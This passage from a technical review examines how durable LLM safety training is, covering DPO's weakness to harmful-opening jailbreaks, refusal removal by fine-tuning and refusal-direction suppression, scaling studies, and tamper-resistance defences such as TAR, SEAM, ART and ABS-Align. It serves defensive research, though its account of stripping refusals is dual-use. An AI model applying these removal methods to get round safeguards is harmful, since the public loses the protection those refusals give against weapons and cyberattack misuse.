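Some jailbreaks make the model continue from a harmful opening, past the point where it would normally refuse. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, trace DPO's weakness here to its formula. For each pair of answers, let s be how many times more likely the safe answer has become since training began, and h the same for the harmful answer. The strength of DPO's push on that pair is proportional to

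h^β / (s^β + h^β),

where β is a setting, 0.5 in their experiments. At the start, s and h are both 1 and the value is 0.5. If the safe answer becomes ten times as likely and the harmful one a tenth as likely, the value falls to 0.09. But it also falls to 0.09 if the safe answer stays exactly as likely as before and the harmful one becomes a hundredth as likely. DPO therefore eases off once the gap is wide enough, even if the model has learned to avoid one harmful answer without learning to refuse.

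In their tests, DPO made the model less likely than the original to refuse after a harmful opening. Their own method, DOOR, has two separate training objectives. One trains the model to refuse after harmful openings of varying length, and keeps pushing it towards refusal throughout training. The other makes harmful answers less likely. A weighted version puts more emphasis on words such as "cannot", which turn an answer into a refusal.

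| Training | Llama-3-8B: harmful opening | Llama-3-8B: long conversation | Gemma-2-2B: harmful opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 54.7% | 52.1% | 34.6% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 52.1% | 6.0% |
| Supervised, with harmful openings | 7.1% | 51.1% | 1.0% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 48.9% | 0.9% |
| DOOR, weighted | 3.4% | 44.7% | 0.5% |

The figures are attack success rates. Most of the improvement over DPO came from supervised training on harmful openings, and DOOR added a little more. DPO also improved when its training pairs included harmful openings, so the data mattered as well as the formula. None of the methods helped Llama much against attacks spread over several turns.

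*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports the effect of further tuning, which Zhao and colleagues did not test. A version of Gemma 2 9B trained to refuse partway through an answer did so 90% of the time after a harmful opening of 100 tokens. After a brief round of harmless instruction tuning, the rate fell to 10%. A separate check that reads the model's activations still produced refusals more than 99% of the time, even after much longer tuning. This is a point in favour of side modules for honest recipients who want to adapt a model, although a hostile recipient can leave the check out.

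### Reinforcement learning

Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, come closest to a controlled test. They compared two forms of reinforcement learning on the same base models with the same safety data. In the standard form, GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. Their variant, FRPO, aims for a model that would still earn a high reward after the worst change that further fine-tuning could plausibly make. Mathematically, it replaces the average reward with

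−λ × log(average of e^(−reward/λ)).

Suppose a model earns 1 for refusing a harmful request and 0 for answering it, and refuses nine times out of ten. Its average reward is 0.9. With λ = 0.2, the value used for safety training, FRPO's formula gives it only 0.45, but would give 0.9 to a model that earned 0.9 every time. FRPO penalises occasional failures heavily because later training could make them common.

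After further fine-tuning on general instructions or maths, the FRPO versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B kept more of their safety than the GRPO versions. For Mistral, the advantage held across 48 combinations of fine-tuning settings. The two Mistral versions scored 56.2% and 55.5% on the new maths task, so the advantage didn't come from learning less. FRPO also helped preserve maths ability. When a model trained on competition maths was then trained to code, its maths accuracy fell from 73% to 42% with GRPO but only to 65% with FRPO.

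Two kinds of reinforcement learning can differ a good deal in how well their results last, so we can infer little about durability from the fact that a developer used reinforcement learning. Sabbaghi and colleagues did not train supervised or DPO versions on the same data. They also tested with harmless fine-tuning, whereas hardened models have to withstand people trying to remove the safeguards.

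Reinforcement learning produces a weight delta that is sparse but has nearly full rank. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after this stage, counting DPO as reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights unchanged, while supervised training left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The changed weights were spread over nearly every matrix, and each matrix's update had almost full rank. A LoRA update, by contrast, can change every weight but has low rank.

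They attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text close to what the model would have written. Rounding may also contribute, since they compared weights in bfloat16, which loses very small changes.

A sparse delta should be easy to compress, but it doesn't show which weights produce refusals. DPO still changed about 1.5 billion of the 8 billion weights in one model. A joint delta would normally include a supervised stage too, and its dense changes would hide the sparse ones. Mukherjee and colleagues also didn't test whether sparse updates survive later fine-tuning any better than dense ones.

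### Full and low-rank updates

In the *CLEAR* comparison on Llama 3 8B, ordinary LoRA and full training gave almost the same safety and maths results. This doesn't fit well with Mou and colleagues' claim that LoRA keeps safety from interfering with other abilities.

Neither result shows which update lasts longer. The nearest evidence is an exploratory test in *CLEAR* that slightly disturbed a Gemma model's activations at three depths. Attacks succeeded 22% to 47% of the time after full training and 31% to 54% of the time with ordinary LoRA. Full training did modestly better, but the test disturbed activations rather than fine-tuning the weights, and it covered only one small model.

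### Why released models can't settle the question

Released models differ in how easily they lose their safety. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, used six fine-tuning methods to attack chat versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral, GLM-4 and Gemma 2, all with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Gemma 2 kept its refusals under five of the six methods, while the other models were much easier to change. The models mostly kept their general ability. Their average score was 74.7 before the attacks and between 68.5 and 75.7 afterwards, depending on the method.

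Gemma 2's resistance may come from the way Google taught it to refuse, but it could also come from its architecture or pretraining, which differ across the four models. The experiment varied the later fine-tuning, not the original safety training, and the developers don't disclose their safety data and full training recipes.

The base model alone can greatly affect how well safety training works. When Nguyen and colleagues applied the same ORPO training to three pretrained models, jailbreaks succeeded 21.8% of the time on Llama 3.1, 18.8% on Qwen3 and 3.4% on Gemma 2. *Beyond SFT* (2025) reports that supervised safety training clearly helped a reasoning model from DeepSeek but hardly helped one from IBM's Granite family. Durability also varies by model, as the DPO results for Mistral and Vicuna showed. The durability tests all used models from 2023 and 2024, so they provide little direct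 evidence about the reasoning models developers release now.

Zhang, Li and colleagues also tried to restore safety to Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 after the attacks. DPO generally worked best, though it noticeably reduced Llama's general ability. The test here was whether models refused harmful questions, so this result is consistent with DPO's weakness after harmful openings. One of two public safety datasets worked clearly better than the other. When Gemma 2 had resisted an attack, extra safety training sometimes made it less safe. Over five rounds of removing and restoring Llama's safety, both removal and restoration became less effective, and its general ability declined modestly.

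## Does removal get harder as models grow?

Most of the models studied so far had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and developers now publish far larger ones. Size could change how easily someone can remove the refusals and how much harm the model can do afterwards. A StrongREJECT score doesn't separate these effects, because it rises both when a model refuses less often and when its harmful answers get better. Published tests give no sign that refusals are harder to remove deliberately from larger models, and a few suggest they are easier to remove, but the harm a model can do after removal clearly grows with size.

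### Why safety training might fade faster in a larger model

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang et al., 2024) offers a theory of why further training undoes safety training so easily. A model learns from an enormous pretraining dataset and then from a tiny safety dataset. According to the theory, training it on new data erases far more of what it learned from the small dataset than from the large one, a tendency called elasticity.

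Their theorem treats a language model as a compression program. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in few bits, so the compression it achieves on a dataset measures how well it has learned that dataset. Let D₁ be the pretraining data, D₂ the safety data and D₃ the new data, and let bars stand for the amount of data:

k = |D₁| / |D₂| and l = |D₃| / |D₂|.

The theorem assumes that k is very large and l very small. If γ₁ and γ₂ are the normalised compression rates on the pretraining and safety data, then

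dγ₂/dl = Θ(k × dγ₁/dl).

New data disturbs the model's fit to the safety data about k times as fast as its fit to the pretraining data, where k is the size of the pretraining dataset divided by the size of the safety dataset. (Θ means "up to a constant factor".) With 3 trillion tokens of pretraining and 3 million tokens of safety training, k would be a million. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end. The same force pulls on both springs, but nearly all the stretching happens in the softer one, which represents the safety data.

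The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It describes a model trained on all three datasets at once, but in practice the new data comes last. It also assumes that the datasets are independent and that the probabilities of texts in each follow the same Pareto distribution (a few common texts and a long tail of rare ones). Ji and colleagues name the choice of distribution as their main theoretical limitation. The independence assumption fits an attack poorly, since an attacker would choose data that directly opposes the safety data.

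The paper's signs are also inconsistent. It defines the normalised rate as a constant minus the compression rate, so a higher value should mean a better fit, but it interprets a rise as a worse fit. This affects the claim that the fit worsens, but not the factor k. The formula also doesn't include model size. Its prediction is about the amount of data, though larger models usually get more pretraining data, which would raise k.

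The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem. In the first, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models in three stages and saved the model after each one. They then trained the saved versions of each model on one another's answers. Training a later version on an earlier version's answers produced a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, although some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case).

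In the second, they trained Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B to write positive film reviews or give safe replies, then trained them on smaller amounts of data showing the opposite behaviour. The models with the most initial training had the highest scores at first, but their scores fell fastest and ended lowest. The scores then levelled off, which Ji and colleagues take as a sign that the models were by then close to their pretrained behaviour.

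When the second experiment was repeated on Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the initial fall was faster in larger models. Another test used copies of TinyLlama, a small model, saved at different points in pretraining. The copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens reverted faster than the copy pretrained on 2 trillion. This is the cleaner test because only the amount of pretraining changes.

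Three sizes up to 7 billion parameters don't establish a trend for much larger models. Ji and colleagues also tested a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, but only with film reviews. The test showed that reversion still happens at that size, but not that it is stronger. They leave measuring whether elasticity increases with size to future work.

*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) provides more direct evidence on size. It tested 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger models learned harmful behaviour from minimal exposure to harmful data more quickly than the smaller ones. One plausible reason is that larger models learn most things from fewer examples.

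Elasticity isn't specific to safety. When Ji and colleagues reversed the order and trained on negative reviews first, the models reverted in much the same way. The instruction tuning in a joint delta also comes from a small dataset, so it should be fragile too. In practice, though, the useful skills tend to survive an attack, presumably because the attacker's training exercises them while it weakens the refusals.

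### Wider safety basins protect against a different kind of change

A finding by Peng and colleagues seems to point the other way. The safety basin, the region around a chat model's weights in which its refusals survive random changes, was wider in Llama-2-13B-chat than in the 7-billion-parameter version. That was a single comparison, but Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) saw a similar trend in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. When they added random noise to the weights of a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, its performance declined smoothly as the noise increased. Larger models kept their performance up to a certain level of noise and then declined sharply, and that level rose with model size.

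Peng and colleagues had seen ability decline gradually, but Chen and colleagues found such basins for maths, coding and general knowledge as well as for safety. The safety basin was about as wide as the general-ability basin in their Llama and Qwen models but much narrower in their Mistral model, so moderate noise could remove that model's refusals while leaving it otherwise usable.

But someone who wants to remove the refusals chooses deliberately how to change the weights. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, even the smallest step they tested ruined every ability they looked at in every model.

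Simple geometry shows how both results can hold. Suppose a model has d weights and its refusals are sensitive to movement in only one direction. Random noise that changes each weight by about σ moves the model a total distance of about σ√d, but only about σ of that lies along the sensitive direction. A deliberate change can move the model entirely along that direction, so it can do the same damage with √d times less movement. That factor is about 84,000 for 7 billion weights and about 265,000 for 70 billion. Real models are more complicated, but a larger one can clearly be more robust to noise without being any harder to attack.

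Fine-tuning's effect on safety falls somewhere between that of random noise and that of the worst direction. Chen and colleagues compared three kinds of fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B. Along the line from the model to Alibaba's own further-trained version, safety lasted about as long as it did along a random line. It lasted for a shorter distance with an ordinary instruction dataset, which differed more from the original training data. With harmful data, safety collapsed quickly while maths, coding and general knowledge stayed intact. Chen and colleagues describe harmful fine-tuning as movement close to the worst direction, but the worst direction destroyed every ability, which makes it less useful to an attacker.

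If a wide basin protected honest customers who fine-tune a model, large models should lose less safety than small ones. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) provide a test in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*. They fine-tuned Llama 3 models on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of them refusals. The share of harmful biology requests that the models answered rose from 2% to 26% at 1 billion parameters, from 0% to 86% at 8 billion, and from 3% to 77% at 405 billion. For Qwen2.5, it rose from 43% to 91% at 7 billion and from 21% to 94% at 72 billion.

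These figures show that size alone doesn't protect safety fine-tuning from removal, but they don't prove that larger models are more fragile, because the training settings varied between sizes.

### Tampering with models of different sizes

Studies of removal are hard to compare because they use different models, attacks and scores. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same procedure to 21 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. These included pretrained models, their post-trained versions (with the developer's full fine-tuning) and five hardened variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

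The tests covered nine kinds of tampering. Eight changed the weights, including two that used only harmless training data to imitate an accident. The ninth changed the model's internal representations while it ran. An automatic search tried 40 configurations of each weight change on each model. The ninth method required too much compute to search this way.

Hossain and colleagues kept the configuration with the highest StrongREJECT score from each search, provided the model lost no more than 10% of its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The limit is relative, so a model that started at 45% had to keep at least 40.5%. Without it, they could have selected a configuration that badly damaged the model's general ability. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 59% to 18% under one attack that had no penalty for lost ability.

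All 21 models ended with a worst-case score above 0.74. For the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, it was between 0.86 and 0.90. Each score is the highest of several hundred attempts on that model, which slightly overstates the attacker's success. But a real attacker can also try many times and keep the best result.

Smaller models scored lower, mainly because their answers were worse. Averaged over the malicious attacks, the pretrained Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 0.76 and the one with 8 billion scored 0.84. They refused at nearly the same rate, 12% and 10%. By the StrongREJECT formula, the difference in refusal rates accounts for only about 0.02 of the 0.08 gap between the scores. The rest comes from the small model's vaguer and less convincing answers.

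The benchmark also shows what a joint delta is worth after an attack. Hossain and colleagues attacked pretrained models, which lack the delta, as well as their post-trained versions, and broke down the scores:

| Model after malicious tampering | Version | Requests refused | Specificity of answers (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | Pretrained | 9% | 4.76 |
| | Post-trained | 15% | 4.60 |
| Qwen3 8B | Pretrained | 10% | 4.80 |
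| | Post-trained | 11% | 4.73 |
| Llama 3 1B | Pretrained | 20% | 4.33 |
| | Post-trained | 12% | 4.71 |
| Llama 3 8B | Pretrained | 10% | 4.78 |
| | Post-trained | 10% | 4.82 |

Post-training seemed to help slightly in Qwen3. The post-trained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.76, compared with 0.84 for its pretrained counterpart, because it refused more and gave weaker answers. At 8 billion parameters, the two models refused almost equally often, and most of the remaining advantage came from weaker answers. In Llama 3, post-training made the scores worse. Meta's instruction tuning had made the model better at answering requests, and the model kept that skill after it stopped refusing, so a hostile recipient of such a delta loses little besides the safety training.

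The Qwen3 result may partly reflect how the benchmark ran the model. Hossain and colleagues read ten replies from each of several models and found that, before any tampering, the post-trained Qwen3-4B refused five of the requests and gave incoherent replies to the other five. A popular chat model shouldn't normally be incoherent, so the test format may not have suited it, and this could also explain some of the weakness after tampering.

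In preliminary tests, two larger models had scores similar to or higher than those of their 8-billion-parameter counterparts. Under one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.81, while Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-parameter version scored 0.83. Under a second kind of attack, Qwen3-32B scored 0.88 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.89.

Hossain and colleagues conclude only that the larger models were about as vulnerable as the smaller ones. The evidence supports that, but not the stronger claim that the larger models were easier to strip. The search made 30 attempts on them rather than 40, and the training data seems to have differed as well. The paper also gives no breakdown for these models, so the 0.93 could reflect better answers rather than fewer refusals.

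Removal has since worked on a much larger model. *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (Shi, Chen and Shen, September 2026) reports that a known attack cut the refusal rate of a 320-billion-parameter model by 41 to 89 percentage points on seven benchmarks. The paper detected no loss of ability, though the model still refused some requests.

Larger models are harder to alter in practice because the attacker needs enough hardware to load and modify them. Dombrowski and colleagues couldn't remove the safeguards from Llama 3.1 405B with their standard software on the eight processors they had, so they had to write a separate version for that model. The hardware requirement is an obstacle for a hobbyist but not for a well-funded group, and it has nothing to do with how well the model learned to refuse.

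### What removal exposes

A stripped model can only be as dangerous as its knowledge allows. To measure this, Dombrowski and colleagues tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 chat models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters before and after removing their safeguards. They combined two measurements:

effective dangerous capability = hazardous knowledge × compliance.

Hazardous knowledge is a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about topics related to weapons and cyberattacks. The questions are mostly harmless, so models rarely refuse them. Compliance is the share of openly harmful requests that a model answers. The safety gap is the product of hazardous knowledge and compliance after removal, minus the same product before removal.

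The table shows the biology results for removal by harmful fine-tuning:

| Model | Knowledge after removal | Compliance before | Compliance after | Product before | Product after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 57% | 2% | 58% | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67% | 3% | 70% | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 0% | 73% | 0.00 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 18% | 78% | 0.15 | 0.64 |
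| Llama 3.1 405B | 85% | 3% | 80% | 0.03 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 45% | 74% | 51% | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 67% | 75% | 79% | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75% | 43% | 98% | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 82% | 20% | 95% | 0.16 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 84% | 21% | 92% | 0.18 | 0.77 |

In the Llama models, the capability exposed by removing safety training rose from 0.33 in the smallest model to 0.68 in the largest. It also rose from 0.22 to 0.64 for chemistry and from 0.21 to 0.54 for cyberattacks. Removing the safety training barely changed what the models knew, so the training had suppressed harmful answers without removing the knowledge behind them.

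The product probably understates the growth, because each question has four options and a model that knew nothing would still get 25% right by guessing. On a scale where guessing scores 0% and answering every question correctly scores 100%, the 1-billion-parameter Llama model scored 43% and the 405-billion-parameter one scored 80%. With this correction, the exposed capability rises from 0.25 to 0.64, or about two and a half times.

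The safety gap is a less reliable guide than the exposed capability, because it also depends on how much a model refused before removal. Llama 3.3 70B had a slightly smaller gap than the 8-billion-parameter model, but only because the 70B already answered 18% of the harmful requests. In the Qwen family, the two smallest models already answered about three-quarters of the harmful biology requests, so there was much less refusal to remove. The gap widens with size partly because the larger models refused more of these requests. Exposed capability levelled off between 32 and 72 billion parameters.

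Removal also did less damage to the largest Llama model. On 100 harmless trivia questions, the quality score fell from 0.97 to 0.92 for the 405-billion-parameter model and from 0.80 to 0.58 for the 1-billion-parameter one. A hostile recipient of the large model therefore gets more knowledge and loses less of the model's usefulness by removing the safety tuning.

Multiplying the two measurements gives a crude estimate of danger, because a model that can pick the right answer from four can't necessarily plan or carry out an attack. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overestimate what a model can do. They tested only two model families, both from 2024 and with ordinary safety training.

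A developer who tests only models whose refusals still work would see almost none of the growth in danger. Before removal, the product was 0.01 for the smallest Llama model and 0.03 for the largest.

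## Can a delta be built to resist removal?

No delta can change a base model that the recipient already has. Hardening a fine-tuned model (training it so that its refusals are hard to remove) can therefore protect only the abilities the delta adds.

### How much there is to protect

Let H(M) be the most harm that an attacker with a given budget can get out of a model M, after altering it in whatever way works best. Someone with a base B and a delta Δ can start from either B or B + Δ, so the harm within their reach is

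the larger of H(B) and H(B + Δ).

Hardening lowers only H(B + Δ). Once that falls to H(B), more hardening gains nothing, because the attacker can start from the base instead.

Hardening a safety delta protects almost nothing, since the base already has all the useful abilities. A joint delta on a pretrained base does add some useful ability, but perhaps not much, since Hossain and colleagues found in TamperBench that tampered pretrained models gave harmful answers nearly as specific as those of tampered chat models. The difference between pretrained and further-trained models may be larger for the reasoning models of 2026.

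A developer can ship any hardened model as a delta by subtracting the base weights and publishing the result. The designs below each harden one set of weights, and their tests attack only that set. But an attacker who has the delta could also start from other weights, such as B + ½Δ, which might have much of the added ability and little of the resistance.

### Training against simulated tampering

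Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, make the attack part of the training. Their method, TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), works in a loop:

1. Start from a model with an ordinary safeguard, such as refusal training.
2. Run a short simulated attack on it by fine-tuning it on harmful data.
3. Measure how unsafe the attacked version is.
4. Return to the weights from before the attack and adjust them so that the same attack would do less damage.
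5. Repeat with other attacks, while penalising any change in how the model handles harmless text.

The training minimises

λ₁ × (average harm after a simulated attack) + λ₂ × (damage on harmless text),

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. In principle, step 4 should trace the effect of every weight through the whole attack, which would be very expensive. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights. It calculates the correction at the attacked weights and applies it to the original ones.

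The measure of harm in step 3 was crucial. For hiding hazardous knowledge, training the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about the next token worked better than the obvious choice of maximizing the attacker's training loss. Maximizing the loss made it rise sharply for the first few steps of an attack, but it then came back down. Training for uncertainty eventually blocked the simulated attacker from start to finish.

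TAR hid knowledge much better than it preserved refusals. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, accuracy on biosecurity questions averaged 35.2% after tampering, compared with 70.5% for the unprotected model and 25% for guessing. The four other methods in the comparison all ended above 61%. In the refusal test, the attack success rate after tampering was 63.9% with TAR and 72.5% without it. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points in the versions with hidden knowledge, and it lowered the refusal version's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

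Independent tests have been less favourable. Hossain and colleagues attacked the hardened model that the TAR team released. Its worst-case StrongREJECT score was 0.76, which was 0.12 lower than the ordinary chat model's. But before any attack, the hardened model's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. About 0.08 of that loss came from answers in the wrong format and the rest from wrong answers. A model this weak probably also gives worse harmful answers, so some of the 0.12 reduction may reflect lost ability rather than safety.

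Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance was uneven against LoRA-style fine-tuning and some unfamiliar training settings. They report that further training can patch a specific weakness and expect later work to close the gaps easily. That hasn't happened in TamperBench. When Hossain and colleagues trained TAR models themselves, the average score under malicious attacks fell from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and did not improve on two other models.

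All these tests used complete models. TAR started from a chat model Meta had already published, so the difference in weights between that model and the TAR version is only a safety delta. To protect anything, a developer would have to apply TAR to a chat model it had kept private and ship the result as a joint delta.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, simulate a much smaller attack. During safety training, they shift the weights in the direction that harmful training would take them and check how much better the model becomes at producing harmful answers. The training then penalises that improvement:

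penalty = harmful loss before the shift − harmful loss after it.

A small penalty means the model learns little from harmful data. Huang and colleagues designed Booster for fine-tuning services, where customers upload data and the provider runs the training. The provider can limit what customers do, but someone who has the weights can train for as long as they like.

The TamperBench results reflect this difference. Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster's settings against a weakened attack, a short training run in which only 2% of the data was harmful. On Qwen3-8B, the tuned version cut the StrongREJECT score after the attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On the pretrained Llama-3-8B, the score fell only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, every tuned and untuned version of Booster and TAR scored at least 0.82.

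So Booster could be useful in a delta for honest recipients who later fine-tune the model on data they haven't checked carefully, but it wouldn't stop anyone who wants to remove the refusals. The same holds for the other defences that Hossain and colleagues trained. They applied seven to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Two of them reduced the Llama models' MMLU-Pro accuracy to between 0.07 and 0.09, yet the average harmfulness score after malicious attacks was at least 0.70.

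### Making harmful training damage the model

TAR and Booster are meant to make harmful training ineffective. SEAM, introduced in *Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025), instead trains a model to lose its general ability if it learns from harmful data.

The idea depends on gradients. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the loss fastest, so training moves the other way. Let g_h be the gradient on harmful data and g_b the gradient on ordinary data. A harmful training step of size η changes the loss on ordinary data by approximately

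−η × (g_h · g_b).

SEAM adds the cosine similarity between the gradients on harmful and ordinary data to its training objective and pushes it towards −1, so that the two gradients point in opposite directions. A fine-tuning step that teaches the model to answer harmful requests then raises its loss on ordinary data, and the model gets worse at everything else. If the gradients pointed in similar directions, the same step would lower both losses.

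Two more terms complete the objective. One makes harmful answers less likely from the start, so an attacker needs more training steps and does more damage in the process. The other trains the model to refuse, which also keeps it stable. Without the refusal term, the model's general ability fell almost to the level of random guessing before any attack.

Wang and colleagues tested SEAM on whole models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In one test on Llama 2 7B, they built the trap with some categories of harm and attacked the model with others. The harm score is a classifier's average rating of the replies, and ability is average accuracy on four general tests:

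| Harmful training | Ordinary model: harm | Ordinary model: ability | SEAM: harm | SEAM: ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 51.6% | 3.8% | 50.9% |
| Weakest | 27.1% | 51.9% | 11.7% | 49.7% |
| Medium | 79.2% | 49.1% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Strongest | 77.5% | 48.9% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The stronger attacks destroyed the SEAM model's ability, as intended. The weakest attack made the model somewhat more harmful but left nearly all its ability intact. That result barely meets the definition of a compromised model that Wang and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, which is harm above 10% and ability above 30%.

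In these tests, the SEAM model could still learn ordinary tasks, and training it on harmless requests about sensitive subjects cut its false refusals from 16% to 8%. The most promising result for a careless recipient came from an otherwise ordinary training set in which a fifth of the data was harmful. The harm score rose to 76.6% for the unprotected model but only 9.5% for the SEAM model, which kept its ability.

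A hostile recipient loses little if the trap ruins the model, since they can start again from a fresh copy of the file. They can also look for an attack that avoids the trap. Wang and colleagues tried several such attacks without success, but they left for future work attacks optimised to preserve the model's abilities. If the trap were shipped as a delta, it would exist only in the weights produced by adding the delta to the base model.

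Other researchers have tried to make harmful training slow rather than destructive. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) reports fundamental limits on that approach and suggests cryptographic methods or changes to the model's architecture instead. Tse and colleagues describe early proposals to encrypt the weights, or to manage keys on the graphics processor, so that a model runs only after authorised decryption. A developer could lock a delta this way, which would protect the added abilities until someone extracted the decrypted weights. Nobody has demonstrated such a scheme on a frontier-scale model, and it would not lock a base model whose weights are public.

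### Removing refusals without any training

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that resistance to one kind of tampering doesn't guarantee resistance to another. TAR and SEAM defend against fine-tuning. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (May 2026) tested them against two known methods that involve no training. One suppresses the model's refusal direction, and the other starts the model's reply for it. The attack success rate against the hardened models reached between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and set of requests.

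Suppressing the refusal direction was much the more effective of the two. The table shows the attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of harmful requests, before and after suppression:

| Model | BeaverTails | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat model | 13% → 85% | 5% → 97% | 7% → 97% |
| With SEAM | 2% → 73% | 0% → 96% | 1% → 93% |
| With TAR | 5% → 26% | 4% → 62% | 29% → 33% |

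SEAM gave very little protection, which makes sense because its trap responds to harmful training and this attack involves no harmful training. TAR did better, but its MMLU accuracy was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the ordinary model.

The percentages somewhat favour the attacker, because Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of many variants of the attack worked on it. With a single variant chosen in advance, the BeaverTails rate was 58% for SEAM and 6% for TAR. Kuo and colleagues also trained their own versions of both defences, on data that the SEAM team hadn't used, so the original developers' versions might have given different results.

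TAR's figures are inconsistent too. Its HarmBench result is 33% in one of the paper's tables and 77% in another that should show the same search. In a separate experiment with the same base model, suppression succeeded against TAR on BeaverTails 83% of the time, rather than 26%. These problems don't change the general conclusion, but they make TAR's apparent advantage over SEAM less certain.

Tamirisa and colleagues had claimed only that TAR resists fine-tuning, so the new attacks exposed a gap in its coverage but did not disprove the original results. Kuo and colleagues propose a fix called abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART. "Abliteration" is the common name for removing refusals by suppressing a direction. ART follows the same logic as TAR but simulates a different attack. At each training step, it removes the refusals from a temporary version of the model, choosing the removal that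 makes harmful answers most likely. It then adjusts the real weights to make those answers less likely in the altered version. A second loss term trains the unaltered model to refuse.

ART made suppression less successful but did not prevent it. On Gemma 3 1B, it lowered the success rate of suppression from 93% to 49%, but the model began to refuse 11% of harmless instructions. On Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 99% to 65%, while fine-tuning worked about as well as before (76.8%, compared with 76.6%). Adding ART to TAR brought the two rates to 67% and 43%, the best combined result in the study. Kuo and colleagues tested complete models built from public chat models, so ART shipped as a delta would also be only a safety delta.

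Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, address a weakness that makes such attacks easy, namely that refusals depend on a small part of the network. Their method, ABS-Align, forces the model to learn refusals again elsewhere:

1. Rank the neurons (single units in the feed-forward layers) by how strongly they respond to the difference between harmful requests and similar harmless ones.
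2. Switch off the most important group and freeze all the neurons on the list.
3. Train the rest of the model with DPO to prefer safe answers.
4. Switch off the next group at regular intervals and continue training, until the whole list is off.
5. Switch all of them back on.

The finished model has its old refusal neurons as well as whatever replaced them. Switching the neurons off gradually was important. Under an attack that disables refusal neurons, Gemma 2 2B's StrongREJECT score was 0.71 without a defence and 0.23 with ABS-Align. It was 0.38 when Dashtbani and Dmitrienko switched off all the neurons at the start, and 0.52 when they used the same DPO training without switching off any.

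ABS-Align also held up against suppression of the refusal direction, an attack that its training didn't simulate. It lowered the attack's score from 0.75 to 0.05 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.70 to 0.09 on Qwen3-4B. The weakest result was on Llama 3.2 3B, where the score fell from 0.57 to 0.30. Giving the neuron attack three times as many rounds raised its scores only moderately, to between 0.25 and 0.39 across the four models. General knowledge scores fell by at most about 3 points, and false refusals rose on only one model, from 2% to 4%.

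These results are much better than ART's, though the two teams used different models, attacks and scores. The main gap is that Dashtbani and Dmitrienko exclude fine-tuning from their threat model. Spreading refusals across more neurons would not obviously stop an attacker from training the whole network, which defeated every model in TamperBench.

ABS-Align retrains nearly all the weights apart from the first and last blocks, so its delta would be about as large as the model. All four starting models were public chat models, so this would again be a safety delta.

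### Misleading whoever removes the refusals

Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, accepts that the attacker will succeed in removing the refusals and tries to make the resulting answers unreliable. The method trains a model to behave normally until someone removes its refusals, and after that to answer dangerous requests fluently but get something essential wrong.

He builds the decoys from the model's own output. With the refusals removed in a private copy, he collects its answers to hazardous requests and falsifies one critical element in each, leaving the tone, format and remaining content alone. Then he trains the model on

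decoy loss + refusal loss + 2 × drift on harmless text.

He calculates the decoy loss while simulating refusal removal, and the other two losses on the unaltered model. In a second stage, he samples new answers from the altered model, has another model judge them, and uses DPO to favour the flawed answers over the usable ones.

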